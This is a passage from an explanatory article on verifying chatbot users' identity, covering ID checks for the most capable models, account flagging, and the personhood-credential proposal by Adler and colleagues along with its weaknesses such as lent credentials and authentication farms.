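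Requiring ID only for the most capable models greatly reduces the number of people whose documents a company has to collect, but it leaves most accounts as hard to attribute as before. Fraud often requires only fluent messages, which any free chatbot can write, so the company will have no ID for someone who writes them with one of its less capable models.

Flagging suspicious accounts could fill part of this gap, but it relies on the company's judgment about what is suspicious. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic has not explained exactly what leads it to flag an account. A user who asks about poisons for a detective novel can't know whether the question will lead to a request for a passport. Clear criteria would help honest users, but abusers could also use them to avoid being flagged.

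Keeping the documents away from the chatbot company is another partial answer. This works for OpenAI's age check because the company only needs to know whether someone is an adult. But identifying a criminal later requires somebody to keep a record that connects the account to a name, and a hacker or a court could obtain that record.

For attribution, ID checks make most sense for a small number of dangerous capabilities, combined with a secure login to keep other people from using the verified account. Checking every user's ID would put far more people's privacy at risk, and resellers and account buyers could still make the collected names useless for identifying who used an account.

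### Proving that someone is a different person

A company that wants to limit accounts per person may not need anyone's name. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a personhood credential for this purpose. It is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer.

It would work in four steps:

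1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has no earlier credential from it. A state could, for instance, offer one to each holder of a tax number.
2. The person stores the credential on a phone or other device.
3. When they sign up for a chatbot, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the credential is valid which doesn't reveal the credential itself. The chatbot company sees only a pseudonym that is specific to its service.
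4. If the person tries to open another account, the company can tell that the credential has reached its limit there and refuse.

The issuer doesn't learn which services the person uses. A chatbot company and a dating site couldn't match their pseudonyms for the same person, even if both cooperated with the issuer.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can use the internet. But having several issuers lets each person open more accounts. If a chatbot company accepted credentials from five issuers and allowed three accounts on each, one person could open up to 15. That's still a fixed limit, whereas someone who rents phone numbers can open as many accounts as they can afford.

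Credentials would make bans more effective in the same way. A company could suspend the pseudonym of a user who broke its rules and refuse new accounts on that credential. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had needed the same credential for both of her ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI could have stopped her from opening another after the ban, even without knowing her name. She might still have opened one with a credential from another issuer, or with someone else's.

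The main weakness would still be that people can lend or sell their credentials. Leo could ask his mother to verify his second account with her credential, as he did with her phone number. Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if a service sets no limit on how often a credential can be used. If the service allowed only one account per credential, each person could sell only one account per issuer, so a farm would have to recruit people instead of buying SIM cards. The issuer could also reduce the value of old credentials by making them expire or requiring holders to verify themselves again.

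The proposal describes what such a system should achieve but not how to build it. Adler and colleagues point to related projects, including British Columbia's Person Credential, but present no trial with chatbot accounts. If every issuer relied on government ID, people without documents could still be excluded. Issuers that accept other evidence, such as an applicant's social connections, might help them.

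A personhood credential would not by itself link a user's actions to a named person. If police were investigating a fraud, the chatbot company could give them a pseudonym, but the issuer could not tell them whose it was. With a phone number, even a rented one, police could at least ask the carrier about it.
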